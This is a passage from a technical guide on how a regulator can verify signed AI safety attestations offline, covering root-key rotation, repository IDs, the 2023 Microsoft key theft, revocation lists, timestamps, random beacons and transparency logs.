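An authority with only one root key can lose it to a single faulty device. Shyft's *Operational Signing Keys* describes a software project that could no longer read the encrypted backup holding the only recoverable copy of its April 2026 root key. The project saw no sign of theft, but it had to create a new root, effective July 5, which the lost key couldn't sign.

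The Update Framework divides control of the root among several keyholders. Its root file lists public keys, the jobs each key may be used for, and a threshold for each job (the number of keys that must sign). The holders keep the root keys offline and bring them out only to approve changes. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* contrasts them with the "daily-driver" keys used for routine signing.

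The Update Framework tells a verifier's software to accept a new root file only if it meets four conditions:

- Its version number is exactly one higher than that of the current file.
- Enough keys from the current file have signed it to meet the current threshold.
- Enough keys from the new file have signed it to meet the new threshold.
- No key counts more than once towards either threshold.

The signatures from the old keys show that the previous keyholders approved the change, and those from the new keys show that the incoming holders have working keys, which prevents the root from passing to people who can't use it.

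Suppose a regulator gives five officials, A to E, one key each and requires three signatures. Official E retires and F takes over. A year later A, B and C leave, and G, H and I replace them.

| Version | Keyholders | Signers | Signatures that count under the previous version | Signatures that count under this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | Loaded by hand | None needed | None needed |
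| 2 | A, B, C, D, F | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | D, F, G, H, I | A, D, F, G | A, D, F | D, F, G |

Version 2 needs only three signatures because A, B and C appear in both files. Version 3 needs at least four, since only D and F are on both lists.

If someone brings only version 3 to an offline machine that still has version 1, the machine refuses the file, because it needs three signatures and recognises only two of the signers, A and D. If someone brings version 2 as well, the machine can use version 1 to verify version 2, and then version 2 to verify version 3. The Update Framework requires every released version to remain available for this purpose. A machine that is years behind can catch up from a few small files, even if the intermediate ones have expired.

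Only version 1 has to come through an independent channel. Later versions could arrive on the developer's drive, because the developer can't forge one without three of the officials' keys. The developer could still leave out the newest version, and the verifier would need some evidence of freshness to notice.

#### What the threshold protects against

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, and that thefts are independent. A root with one key then has a 5% chance of being compromised. If the root has five keys and requires signatures from three, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about 0.12%, or 1 in 860. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder still, but losing any one key would then block every future change. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost, that would happen in about 23% of years. If only three signatures are required, changes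 are blocked only when at least three keys are lost, and the chance of that is again about 0.12%.

Those figures are too optimistic if all five keys sit in the same safe or on tokens with the same flaw. A thief who gets three keys can appoint a new set of holders, and The Update Framework describes safe recovery from that as nearly impossible. Verifiers then need a new first root, delivered by hand.

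Old keys are especially dangerous to offline machines. A thief who collects the keys of A, B and E cannot use them with version 3, but could still sign a false version 2 for a machine that has only version 1. Departing officials should therefore destroy their private keys, preferably in front of witnesses.

IANA, which manages the top level of the internet's naming system, does this in public. *Root KSK Ceremony 61* lists destroying two old hardware modules among the objectives of the April 30, 2026 ceremony and provides the broadcast and audit footage. In *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, IANA invites the public to observe and recommends reading the draft script first. A regulator might not want a live stream, but it could let the developers send observers.

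Three of five is also the default threshold for Sigstore's own root.

### Matching the name to the right signer

Even when a chain ends at the right root, the name in the certificate can mislead, because names can be changed and reused. GitHub's signing certificates record the names of a repository (a project's store of files) and its owner at the time of signing. An offline check only compares those names with the ones the verifier typed in, so it can't detect that the owner has since changed its name or that someone else has taken the old one.

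Suppose a developer keeps its test results in a repository called "example-ai/safety-tests". In May it renames its account to "example-labs". In June a stranger registers the abandoned name "example-ai", creates a new "safety-tests" repository and signs a claim there. A verifier who checks only for the name "example-ai/safety-tests" will accept the stranger's claim.

GitHub also gives every repository an ID that stays the same through a rename. If the developer's repository has the ID 41827365, the stranger's might be 90315542. GitHub describes how to compare them:

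1. On a connected machine, look up the ID of the repository that should have produced the evidence.
2. On the offline machine, have the checking program print the ID from each certificate it verifies.
3. Reject any attestation with a different ID.

Like a trust root, the expected ID should reach the offline machine separately from the drive. GitHub's download service returns only attestations from the repository that currently has the name, so comparing IDs matters most for files obtained elsewhere, including from a developer's drive.

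A check can also wrongly reject a genuine attestation. One from April contains the name "example-ai", so a check for "example-labs" will fail. GitHub tells users to enter the name recorded in the certificate and then compare the ID.

Company names cause similar trouble, since companies merge, rename themselves and set up subsidiaries with nearly identical names. A regulator that issues its own certificates should include the company's registration number in them and compare that instead of the name. For Sigstore signatures, the verifier has to specify the login provider as well as the signer's identity, because two providers could vouch for different people under the same email address.

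### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

A chain and an ID can both be correct even when a thief has the signer's key. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The official investigation describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. It had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens, which are short signed messages showing that a user has logged in. Microsoft's mail servers found the signatures valid and let the group in.

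The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Its findings on the key are specific:

- Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023.
- Microsoft replaced these keys by hand. After a major cloud outage linked to that process, it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021, and it had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.
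- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too.
- The State Department, a customer, discovered the intrusion through a log available only with a premium licence. By then the group had been in some mailboxes for weeks, and it took about 60,000 emails from that department alone.
- Microsoft investigated 46 theories, but by the end of the review it still didn't know how or when the group had got the key.

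In September 2023 Microsoft publicly said that the stolen key had most probably come from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The board criticised the delay because customers needed accurate facts to judge their own risk.

A stolen key produces valid signatures on safety attestations just as it does on login tokens. The forged tokens left traces in a log when the group used them, but a forged attestation might go straight from a thief to a regulator on a drive without the developer ever seeing it. Where secrecy rules allow, the verifier should send the attestation's digest to a known contact at the developer and ask whether the company signed it.

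If a developer can't say when a thief copied its key, nobody can be sure which earlier signatures are genuine, and the verifier has to decide which ones to accept when handling the revocation.

### What to ask about the signer's keys

A verifier can't tell from a signature how well the signer guards the key, so it has to ask the developer before the first filing. An auditor should check the answers on site, because otherwise the verifier has only the developer's word for them.

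**Where is the private key, and which machines can use it?** The key is best kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. Maruseac and colleagues mention that the OMS tools support PKCS#11, a standard interface for such devices, so a developer can use one to sign models. The hardware prevents copying of the key, but an intruder who controls a connected machine may still be able to request signatures.

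An incident at OpenAI shows why it matters how keys are held. In 2026, attackers hijacked an account belonging to a maintainer of Axios, a popular code library, and published two malicious versions. One of OpenAI's automated workflows downloaded and ran one of them. According to The Hacker News (2026), that workflow had access to the certificate and other material for signing four of OpenAI's Mac applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone altered its software, but the company replaced its certificates and required users to update their apps by May 8. An automated system that downloads outside code shouldn't have access to the key that signs safety claims.

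**Does the developer use separate keys for software releases and safety claims?** A release key may have to sign new builds every day, which is hard to do without automation. A company might sign only a dozen safety claims a year, so the key for those can stay in a locked room between uses. Separate keys also let the developer replace one in an emergency without disrupting the other. The Microsoft case shows that separation on the signer's side isn't enough. Each certificate should state what its key is for, and the verifier's software should reject a safety claim signed with a release key.

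At least two people should have to approve each signature, so that the person who ran the test can't authorise it alone. The developer should also keep a numbered register of everything the key has signed. If the hardware's log shows 14 signatures and the register lists 12 claims, the developer has to explain the other two signatures. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends a similar comparison for login tokens, in which the company records each token it issues and accepts only those on record. The board also recommends keeping access logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

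**When will the key change, and what happens if nobody changes it?** The board suggests replacing login keys automatically, perhaps monthly. Monthly replacement would be excessive for a key that signs once a month, and a yearly change with an automatic alert for overdue keys seems reasonable. If the regulator's certificate authority certifies each new key, the evidence package can include the certificate, and the root on the offline machine can stay the same however often the key changes. The developer should destroy the old private key, and the verifier should keep the old certificate to check earlier claims.

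Roots can change much less often. The root key for the internet's naming system dates from 2010, was first replaced in 2018, and is next due for replacement on October 11, 2026, according to ICANN (2026), which coordinates the system. With gaps that long, staff may never have replaced a root, so a regulator should rehearse a replacement on a spare machine.

**Has the evaluator signed too?** If an outside evaluator countersigns, a thief needs keys from two organisations to forge an attestation. The countersignature also limits what the developer can change after the test. The evaluator should sign its own statement, giving the number of requests, the result, and the digests of the model and the complete evaluation record. A signed letter saying only that it took part would add very little.

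If the evaluator in the invented case signed its full figures (15,000 requests, 92% refused) and sent a copy directly to the regulator, the developer couldn't claim 98% without contradicting that statement. The regulator needs the direct copy because a developer that controls the whole package could leave the evaluator's statement out. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract might still agree to sign the smaller record.

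## Handling revocation without a network

When a developer learns that a thief has copied its signing key, it asks the authority that issued its certificate to revoke the certificate. The thief can still produce signatures that pass the mathematical check, so revocation protects only the verifiers who know about it. A verifier using an offline machine finds out late or not at all.

### How connected computers check

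*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the usual method. An authority publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked, perhaps every hour, day or week. Each list has an issue date, a number that rises with each new list, and a "next update" date by which the authority will issue another. The verifier's software fetches a list recent enough to satisfy local policy and checks it for the certificate's serial number. If a developer reports a theft just after a list comes out, the revocation won't appear until the next one.

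A live status query avoids that wait. The software sends a certificate's serial number to the authority's server, which returns a signed answer about that one certificate. The verifier then has to trust the server, as Cooper points out, whereas untrusted parties can pass along a revocation list because the authority has signed it.

An offline machine can't query whether a key has been revoked, and its copy of the revocation list may go out of date without any warning. The root file that users export from GitHub has no built-in expiry date, and GitHub tells them they won't know about any revocation since they generated it. If a regulator generated the file on July 1, a claim checked on October 1 could pass even though it relies on a key that Sigstore revoked on July 2. The regulator therefore has to set its own expiry date for the file, record it in the import log, and stop using the file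 after that date.

### Four offline substitutes

#### An imported revocation list

1. A member of staff downloads the latest list directly from the issuing authority and carries it to the offline machine on a fresh disc.
2. The machine checks the authority's signature and confirms that the list's number is higher than the last one's.
3. It looks for the serial number of each certificate in the chain below the root.
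4. Staff archive the old list.

Old revocation lists are worth keeping because an authority may stop listing a revoked certificate once it has expired. A verifier who rechecks a three-year-old claim might not find the certificate on the current list, even though the authority had revoked it.

An imported revocation list can't include anything the authority learned after issuing it. Staff also shouldn't use a copy from the developer's drive, because the developer could have picked a genuinely signed list that predates the revocation.

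#### A status response attached at signing

1. When the developer signs a claim, its software asks the authority about the developer's certificate.
2. The authority returns a signed and dated response that the certificate is good.
3. The developer adds the response to the evidence package.
4. The offline machine checks the authority's signature and the serial number, and compares the response's date with the date of signing.

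C2PA, a coalition whose standard records where photos and other media came from, lets signers attach revocation responses to their files. Encypher's program for checking C2PA files on isolated machines fetches nothing and reads revocation evidence only from these attached responses. If the user leaves out an input that controls trust, the program skips that check and leaves the verdict out of its report, which is much better than reporting a pass.

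An attached response covers only the certificate, so someone who stole the developer's signing key could copy a good response from the developer's August filing and attach it to a claim forged in September. If nobody has noticed the theft, the authority will still report the certificate as good.

#### A short-lived certificate

1. The authority issues a certificate that expires almost at once. Sigstore allows ten minutes.
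2. The signer signs the claim, and an independent service records the time.
3. The offline machine checks that the recorded time falls within those ten minutes.

Certificate authorities don't publish revocation data for these short-lived certificates. IETF's *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates* explains that the certificates expire before anyone could detect a theft, report it and distribute the revocation.

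Stolen accounts remain a risk. Sigstore's *Threat Model* leaves dealing with them to the company that runs the login, and recommends that this company provide a way to revoke them. An offline verifier has no list of stolen accounts to import.

#### A regulator's signed bulletin

1. Developers and certificate authorities report stolen keys and accounts to the regulator's office.
2. Every week, the office puts the new reports in a numbered bulletin, along with any changes to trust roots. It issues a bulletin even when it has nothing to report.
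3. The office signs the bulletin and sends it to each offline site by courier.
4. The offline machine checks the signature and confirms that the number follows the last one. If bulletin 31 arrives after bulletin 29, staff know that one is missing.

The bulletin can include only what people have reported, and the courier adds a delay. Anyone who controls the office's key could also leave out a revocation or invent one.

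Border control offers a precedent. Ascertia's *Manage CRLs* describes a service that gives passport inspection systems the revocation lists for the keys that sign passports. Staff can import those lists by hand or download them from a directory kept by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

The bulletin seems the best of the four for a regulator with several offline sites, because it can cover stolen accounts as well as keys. A single laboratory could manage with imported lists.

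### How long a forged claim can pass

With imported lists, three delays add up:

**longest exposure = time to notice the theft + interval between lists + interval between imports**

Suppose the developer in the invented case takes three days to notice a theft, the authority issues a list every day at noon, and the regulator's staff import one every Monday morning. In the worst case:

- **Thursday, September 10, noon:** A thief copies the key and starts signing forged claims.
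- **Sunday, September 13, noon:** The developer notices and reports the theft, just after that day's list has come out.
- **Monday, September 14, noon:** The next list includes the revocation. The regulator's staff collected Sunday's list a few minutes earlier.
- **Monday, September 21, noon:** Staff import a list that includes the revocation.

So a forged claim can pass verification for up to 3 + 1 + 7 = 11 days. If the report and the new list each fell at a random point in the cycle, the average would be 3 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 7 days.

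| Change | Longest exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 + 7 = 11 days |
| The authority issues a list every hour | 3 + 0.04 + 7 = about 10 days |
| The developer notices a theft within one day | 1 + 1 + 7 = 9 days |
| Staff import a list every day | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 days |

The interval between imports is the easiest to shorten. If an import takes half an hour, switching from weekly to daily imports adds three hours of staff time a week. Noticing a theft two days sooner might require the developer to monitor its keys around the clock.

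A regulator who checks only a dozen claims a year can catch more forgeries by holding each verdict for a few days. If a forged claim arrives on Monday, the key used to sign it was stolen by then. If the developer notices the theft by Thursday and Friday's list revokes the key, a regulator who waits for that list before accepting the claim will catch the forgery.

This works only if the three-day estimate for noticing a key theft is right, and that is the least certain number in the formula. Microsoft's stolen key went unnoticed for weeks. If noticing takes 30 days, the longest exposure is 38 days, and daily imports reduce it only to 32. The developer may never notice unless the verifier asks whether it signed the claim.

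The verifier should also log the serial numbers of the certificates behind every claim it accepts. When a new revocation list arrives, the verifier can check the log against it and flag any claim it accepted after a certificate was revoked but before the list arrived.

### When the evidence is out of date

If revocation lists are issued daily but imported weekly, and each list gives the following day as its next update, software that enforces that date will reject every claim for most of the week. Staff may then be tempted to turn off the check altogether. Instead of relying on the next-update date, the regulator should set a maximum age for the list in advance. In the invented case, the maximum is eight days, because the list can be up to a day old when staff collect it and they use it for seven more.

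Past that limit, a verifier that still accepts claims gives a thief a reason to delay the next list, while one that rejects them lets anyone who can delay a courier block a sound claim. Holding the claim until a fixed deadline avoids both problems, and a few days' wait usually matters little for a safety filing.

| Evidence | What to do when it is missing or out of date |
|---|---|
| Imported list | Hold the claim and import a newer list. Reject the claim if none arrives by the deadline |
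| Attached status response | Check the certificate against a current list. If there isn't one, hold the claim |
| Short-lived certificate | Accept an expired certificate if independent proof shows that the signing took place before it expired. Otherwise reject the claim |
| Regulator's bulletin | Hold the claim until every missing bulletin has arrived |

A rejection for lack of evidence isn't a finding of forgery, and the log should keep the two apart.

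### Signatures from before a theft

Revoking a certificate needn't invalidate everything the developer signed with it. If a thief copied the key on September 10, a claim the developer signed on August 21 is still sound. But the thief can backdate a forged claim to August 21, so the verifier needs a date that doesn't depend on the key's holder, such as one from a trusted timestamp.

The verifier also needs the date of the theft. A revocation list gives the date when the authority processed the revocation. According to Cooper, it can also give an "invalidity date", the date on which the theft is known or suspected to have happened. The invalidity date is optional, but the standard strongly encourages authorities to include it. In the invented case, the revocation date is September 13 and the invalidity date is September 10.

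| Evidence of when the developer signed | Decision |
|---|---|
| Timestamp of August 21 on the signature | Accept |
| The developer's own date of August 21 | Reject until the developer signs again with a new key |
| Timestamp of August 21 on the document only | Reject, because a thief could have signed the old document in September |
| Timestamp of September 12 on the signature | Reject, although the authority didn't revoke the certificate until the next day |

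Sigstore's *Timestamps* recommends putting the timestamp on the signature for the reason given in the third row.

If the developer can't say when the key was stolen, as Microsoft couldn't, the verifier should go back to the last date when someone can show that the key was safe, perhaps the date of an auditor's visit. Every signature made since then needs replacing.

Short-lived certificates depend on the same proof of the signing date. They expire before a courier delivers the drive, but the private key still works after expiry. If the signer failed to destroy the key, a thief who finds it a year later can sign with it and attach the old certificate. Only the timestamp shows that the signature was made after the certificate expired. Sigstore's *Security Model* says the verifier needs to know that someone signed the file while the certificate was valid.

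A timestamp service's certificate key can also be stolen. GitLab's *notation-go's timestamp signature generation lacks certificate revocation check* describes a signing library that obtained timestamps without checking whether the service's certificate had been revoked. An offline verifier should import revocation lists for its timestamp services as well as for developers.

### Nikon's mass revocation

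In 2025 Nikon revoked a whole set of certificates because of false content, although no one had reported a stolen key. On August 27 it had released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photos under the C2PA standard, mainly for media organisations and creators who need their work to be highly trusted.

Adam Horshack, who owned the camera, soon found a way around it. He put a picture from a camera without the feature on the Z6 III's memory card and used the multiple-exposure mode to combine it with a blank frame. The Z6 III signed the result as a photo it had taken. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that he didn't have to break the cryptography. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

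Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4 and suspended the service. About two weeks later, it emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on the resulting images could no longer serve as proof of origin. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email. The invalidation affected honest photographers' images as well as Horshack's picture of a pug.

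The revocation still didn't take full effect. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a camera deleted its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, so an unconnected camera could keep signing images. The available verification tools also didn't check for revocation by default. When Horshack made them check, his images failed, as they should have.

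A regulator could easily make the second mistake, so before the first filing it should revoke a dummy certificate, import the revocation list, and confirm that its software rejects a claim signed with that certificate.

### Withdrawing a claim when the key is sound

Nikon's keys were apparently sound, but some of the signed content was false, and the remedy Nikon had was to revoke certificates. A developer that had signed a faulty test result would face the same difficulty. The certificate standard has ten codes for revocation reasons, including a stolen key and a change of affiliation, but none for a false claim.

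Revoking a certificate is also a poor way to withdraw a single claim. If the developer revoked its certificate over one incorrect score, it could cast doubt on sound claims signed with the same key. Verifiers might still accept the incorrect one, because a timestamp would show that the developer signed it before the revocation.

The developer needs to withdraw the claim instead. For example, OpenAI recommended a newer coding test, SWE-bench Pro, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on February 23, 2026. It retracted that recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

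OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the reasons. The company audited the test's 731 public tasks, using automated screening to select suspicious ones for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones, so a score could be too low or too high. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks.

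Suppose a developer signed a claim in March that its model had passed 80% of SWE-bench Pro. After July 8, the signature would still verify and the claim would still be literally true, but a regulator could no longer treat the score as a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't withdraw anyone else's claims. Each developer that had signed a score would have to decide whether to stand by it.

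Finding a fault in a test can also take far longer than discovering that a key was stolen. OpenAI retracted its recommendation after 135 days. If a regulator issued and imported bulletins weekly, that would add at most 14 days to the delay, so more frequent imports would make little difference here.

### A proposed withdrawal notice

What follows is a proposal, not an existing standard. A withdrawal notice could use the same in-toto format as the attestation. In the invented case, suppose the developer discovers that its grader counted 600 empty replies as refusals, so that the true rate is 93%:

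```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "example-safety-attestation",
    "digest": {"sha256": "5d20...c41e"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "example-withdrawal/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "noticeNumber": 7,
    "withdrawnClaim": "refuses at least 98% of hazardous requests",
    "reason": "grader counted 600 empty replies as refusals",
    "faultFound": "2026-09-18",
    "unreliableFrom": "2026-08-21",
    "replacementClaim": "sha256:a83f...27d6"
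  }
}
```

The subject is the attestation's digest rather than the model's name, so the notice can't accidentally withdraw other claims about the same model. A verifier can use the notice number to detect a missing notice, as with the bulletins. The replacement is a new signed claim of 93%, and the developer would leave that field empty if there were no replacement.

The notice needs two dates because faults take effect at different times. A bad grader makes a result unreliable from the day of the test, so the regulator may have to reopen any decision that relied on it. Other results lose their value gradually, for example when later models train on the test questions. The developer might then withdraw the claim only from a certain date, so that earlier decisions still stand.

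An outside evaluator who countersigned the claim should be able to issue a notice too. If neither the developer nor the evaluator will issue one, the regulator can use its own bulletin to tell its staff to stop relying on the claim. The bulletin is also the best way to deliver the developer's notices, because a developer that controls the drive could leave them out.

Someone who steals the developer's key could forge a withdrawal notice to discredit a true claim. The verifier should still put the claim on hold as soon as a notice arrives, then ask the developer to confirm the notice through a contact already on record. Acting on a forged notice causes a few days' delay, while ignoring a genuine one could leave a model in use based on a figure that its developer no longer believes.

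## Dating a claim and detecting an outdated one

Suppose the regulator in the invented case opens the drive on October 5, 2026, and accepts safety claims up to 90 days old. The claim is dated August 21, so it passes the age check. But the developer withdrew the claim on September 18, after finding the fault in its grader. The developer had filled the drive in August, so the drive contains no record of the withdrawal.

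The verifier has three separate questions about time:

- When did the developer run the test and sign the claim?
- Is that recent enough?
- Has anything newer replaced it?

Good evidence can permanently establish when a claim was made. Whether the claim is recent enough depends on the verifier's own rule and the current date. Whether newer evidence exists is the hardest question to answer offline, because the answer can change a minute after the courier leaves.

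### Three ways to show that evidence is recent

When a device reports on its own state, an old report can look just like a new one. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes three ways to tell them apart, all of which also apply to safety claims.

The verifier can send the developer an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the developer adds to the statement before signing. If the signed statement contains that number, the developer must have signed it after the verifier chose the number. Their clocks needn't agree, because the verifier times the round trip on its own clock.

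The challenge dates the signature, but the results may be older. IETF therefore adds two periods together:

**time since the verifier sent the challenge + age of the results at signing < maximum age**

Suppose a courier takes three days to deliver the challenge, the developer takes four to run the test and sign the results, and the evidence takes three to come back. The signature is then at most 10 days old when it arrives. If the developer had signed results that were already 40 days old, the results could be up to 50 days old on arrival. The verifier would learn about those 40 days only if the developer reported them honestly.

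If the evidence contains a signed timestamp, the verifier subtracts it from the current time to get the evidence's age, allowing for some difference between the clocks. Chueayen (2026) warns in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, an individual Internet-Draft, that a date chosen by the signer shows only that the signer signed that date. Secure enclaves often can't supply a more reliable date, because many have access only to an untrusted clock outside the enclave.

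Epoch markers let a verifier check whether a claim is recent. A distributor, the only party that needs a clock, sends the same marker to everyone at intervals. Developers include the latest marker in whatever they sign, and the verifier compares it with those it has received recently. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes several formats, including a counter that only goes up. A developer could easily predict the counter's next value, so the evidence should include the distributor's whole signed marker.

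The regulator's weekly bulletin could carry such a marker. A bulletin might take three days to reach the developer and remain the newest one there for another seven days. If the developer starts a test at the end of that period, the test and the return trip add seven more days. The regulator will have issued two newer bulletins by then, so the verifier has to accept any of the latest three markers, which means accepting evidence up to three weeks old.

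Anyone who controls the delivery of markers can interfere with them. Numbering reveals a missing or out-of-order marker, but the IETF warns that it can't prevent delays. A courier who held back all the September bulletins could make August's evidence look current.

| Method | What has to travel | Does it work by courier? |
|---|---|---|
| Random challenge | The challenge to the developer, then the evidence back | Yes, for a new test. It can't date a test that the developer has already finished |
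| Signed timestamp | The evidence only | Yes, if an independent service supplies the time and the verifier's own clock is right |
| Epoch marker | Markers to both sides, then the evidence | Yes, but the date is imprecise and a late marker can mislead the verifier |

A challenge seems best when the regulator is ordering a new test. The regulator's connected office can choose the number, send it to the developer and give the sealed laboratory a copy on paper, so the challenge doesn't have to travel by courier. The *Epoch Markers* draft requires at least 64 random bits in its nonces, which can be written on a card as 16 hexadecimal characters. Most claims will arrive without a prearranged challenge, so the verifier will need evidence the developer collected at the time.

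### Fixing the date from both sides

A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed no later than a certain time. In the usual procedure:

1. The developer signs the claim and computes a digest of the signature.
2. It sends that digest to an independent timestamp service, which never sees the claim itself.
3. The service adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it.
4. The developer puts this timestamp in the evidence package.
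5. The offline verifier recomputes the digest and checks the service's signature against a certificate it imported beforehand.

The signed statement in the invented case contains digests of the weights, the evaluation record and the test code, so its timestamp shows that those files, as well as the claim, existed by that time.

A timestamp doesn't show how old the files were when they were stamped. A developer could run a test in March and get a timestamp in August. To rule that out, the evaluator can use a random beacon, a public service that publishes an unpredictable number at regular intervals, perhaps once a minute. Nobody could have known the number for noon on August 18 before then, so anything computed from it must have been made after that time.

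Suppose the test used that number and the timestamp is from 4 p.m. on August 21. The developer then finished the test at some point in the 76 hours between noon on August 18 and the timestamp (all times are in Coordinated Universal Time). When the regulator opens the drive on October 5, the results are between 45 and 48 days old. A regulator with a 46-day limit should reject them, because it has to assume the test finished on August 18.

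The verifier needs a trustworthy copy of the beacon's number. Staff can download it and carry it to the machine separately, or the machine can check the beacon's signature with a key they loaded earlier.

#### Making the test depend on the number

The number can be used to date only the parts of the record that depend on it. If the developer ran the test in July and pasted the August number at the top of the record, only the top line would be from August.

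The evaluator's choice of requests should therefore depend on the beacon's number. Suppose the test has a pool of 60,000 hazardous requests, and a program uses the number to pick and order 12,000 of them. The verifier runs the same program offline and checks that the transcripts match the selection. If the developer had run a different random selection of 12,000 in July, it could reuse only about 2,400 of those transcripts in August.

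A developer with more money could run all 60,000 requests in July and pull out the right 12,000 later. Reordering old transcripts is even easier. To prevent both, the answers have to depend on the number. The evaluator could add a short code computed from the number to each request, or use the number to set the random choices the model makes as it generates text. An added code might slightly affect how often the model refuses, so the evaluator should measure that effect first.

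The evaluator also has to announce in advance which number it will use. Suppose the developer claims that the model refuses 98% of the whole pool, but it actually refuses 97.8%. The model would still refuse at least 98% of a random selection of 12,000 requests about one time in 20. A developer that had already run the model on the whole pool could try all 60 numbers from one hour and expect about three to give a passing score.

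Even with these precautions, a single timestamp doesn't show the order of events within the 76 hours. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a separate signed and dated record for each grant application that an AI model scores. Similar records for all 12,000 answers would show roughly when the model produced each one, if the developer didn't control the clock.

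### Transparency logs and their receipts

A transparency log can also date a claim and let other people notice what a developer has signed. The log's operator adds each signed statement to the end of a list and returns a receipt that anyone can check offline.

The receipt relies on a hash tree, another name for the Merkle tree in Sharif's proposal. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, gives an example of a log with eight entries. The operator combines the entries' digests in pairs, reducing eight digests to four, then two, then a single root digest.

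To prove that entry 8 is in the log, the receipt needs only three digests:

1. The verifier computes the digest of entry 8 and combines it with the digest of entry 7.
2. It combines the result with the digest that covers entries 5 and 6.
3. It combines that result with the digest that covers entries 1 to 4, which gives the root.
4. It checks the operator's signature on the root.

If someone has changed entry 8, the verifier gets a different root and the signature check fails. In *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, Steele, Birkholz and colleagues recommend leaving the root out of the receipt so that software has to compute it instead of accepting a supplied one.

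Doubling the log adds only one digest to the proof. For a log with 2^30 entries (about 1.07 billion), the proof needs at most 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

The operator can also use a consistency proof to show that it has only added to the log. The proof connects an older root to a newer one and fails if anyone has changed or removed an earlier entry. In an example by Steele and colleagues, the proof connecting a log of 20 entries to its later version with 104 consists of six digests.

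#### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log, showing the public one that includes the September withdrawal and giving the regulator roots and receipts from another that omits it. Both versions could pass every check described so far. Comparing their roots would reveal the deception, but an offline verifier may see only one version.

Independent organisations called witnesses make that comparison in advance. Each witness keeps a record of the last root it signed and requires a consistency proof from that root to the new one before signing again. The offline machine stores the witnesses' public keys and accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

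Suppose there are five witnesses and the verifier requires three signatures. Two conflicting versions of the log would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If the verifier required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions, but the log would have no acceptable new root whenever any two witnesses were out of service.

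#### Sigstore's log and the IETF's standard

Sigstore's public log already provides this kind of proof for models. As Red Hat described the model-signing format in April 2025, a bundle signed through Sigstore included the log entry's ID, a timestamp and an inclusion proof. A bundle signed with a bare key or an ordinary certificate held only the key or the certificate chain. A model's log entry doesn't cover a separate safety claim, so the developer would have to log that too.

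The IETF has a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Its main standard, RFC 9943 (Birkholz et al., June 2026), specifies a format for signed statements and a thin wrapper for receipts. Before a log registers a statement, it must verify the signer's signature and apply its own published policy. It can't release a receipt until it has registered the statement. The standard leaves the content of statements to their signers, so a regulator could use it for safety claims.

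A false 98% can still get a perfectly good receipt.

Several details affect how an offline verifier should use these receipts:

- Each receipt must identify the log and the subject, but it doesn't have to contain the registration time. A regulator that wants to use receipts as dates should require one.
- A log may issue a new receipt for an old statement, so the receipt's own date could be much later than the registration.
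- Statements may appear in a different order from the one in which people signed them.
- The standard lets a verifier rely on the receipt without checking the developer's signature. An offline verifier should check both, because the log may accept trust roots that the regulator doesn't.

The standard is new, and its tools are still being developed. Slides from a July working group meeting (IETF, 2026) list five examples in RFC 9943 with syntax errors that cause software to reject them. A companion standard for communicating with logs was still in final editing. In one hackathon test at the meeting, participants registered the same statement in two logs that used different kinds of receipt, and both receipts verified. Using two logs offers some of the protection of witnesses, since both operators would have to hide a withdrawal.

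### What a receipt leaves open

The receipt for the August 21 claim contains digests of entries that were in the log when the operator issued the receipt. The developer's withdrawal on September 18 gives the log a new root, but the old receipt still leads to the old root, whose signature is still valid. So the receipt passes the same checks on October 5 as it did in August.

Some kinds of log support proofs that an entry is absent, but the hash tree that Steele and colleagues define supports only inclusion and consistency proofs. A proof of absence would also cover only the log as it stood when the proof was made, so one from August couldn't rule out an entry added in September.

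The regulator can't close this gap completely offline, but it can limit it.

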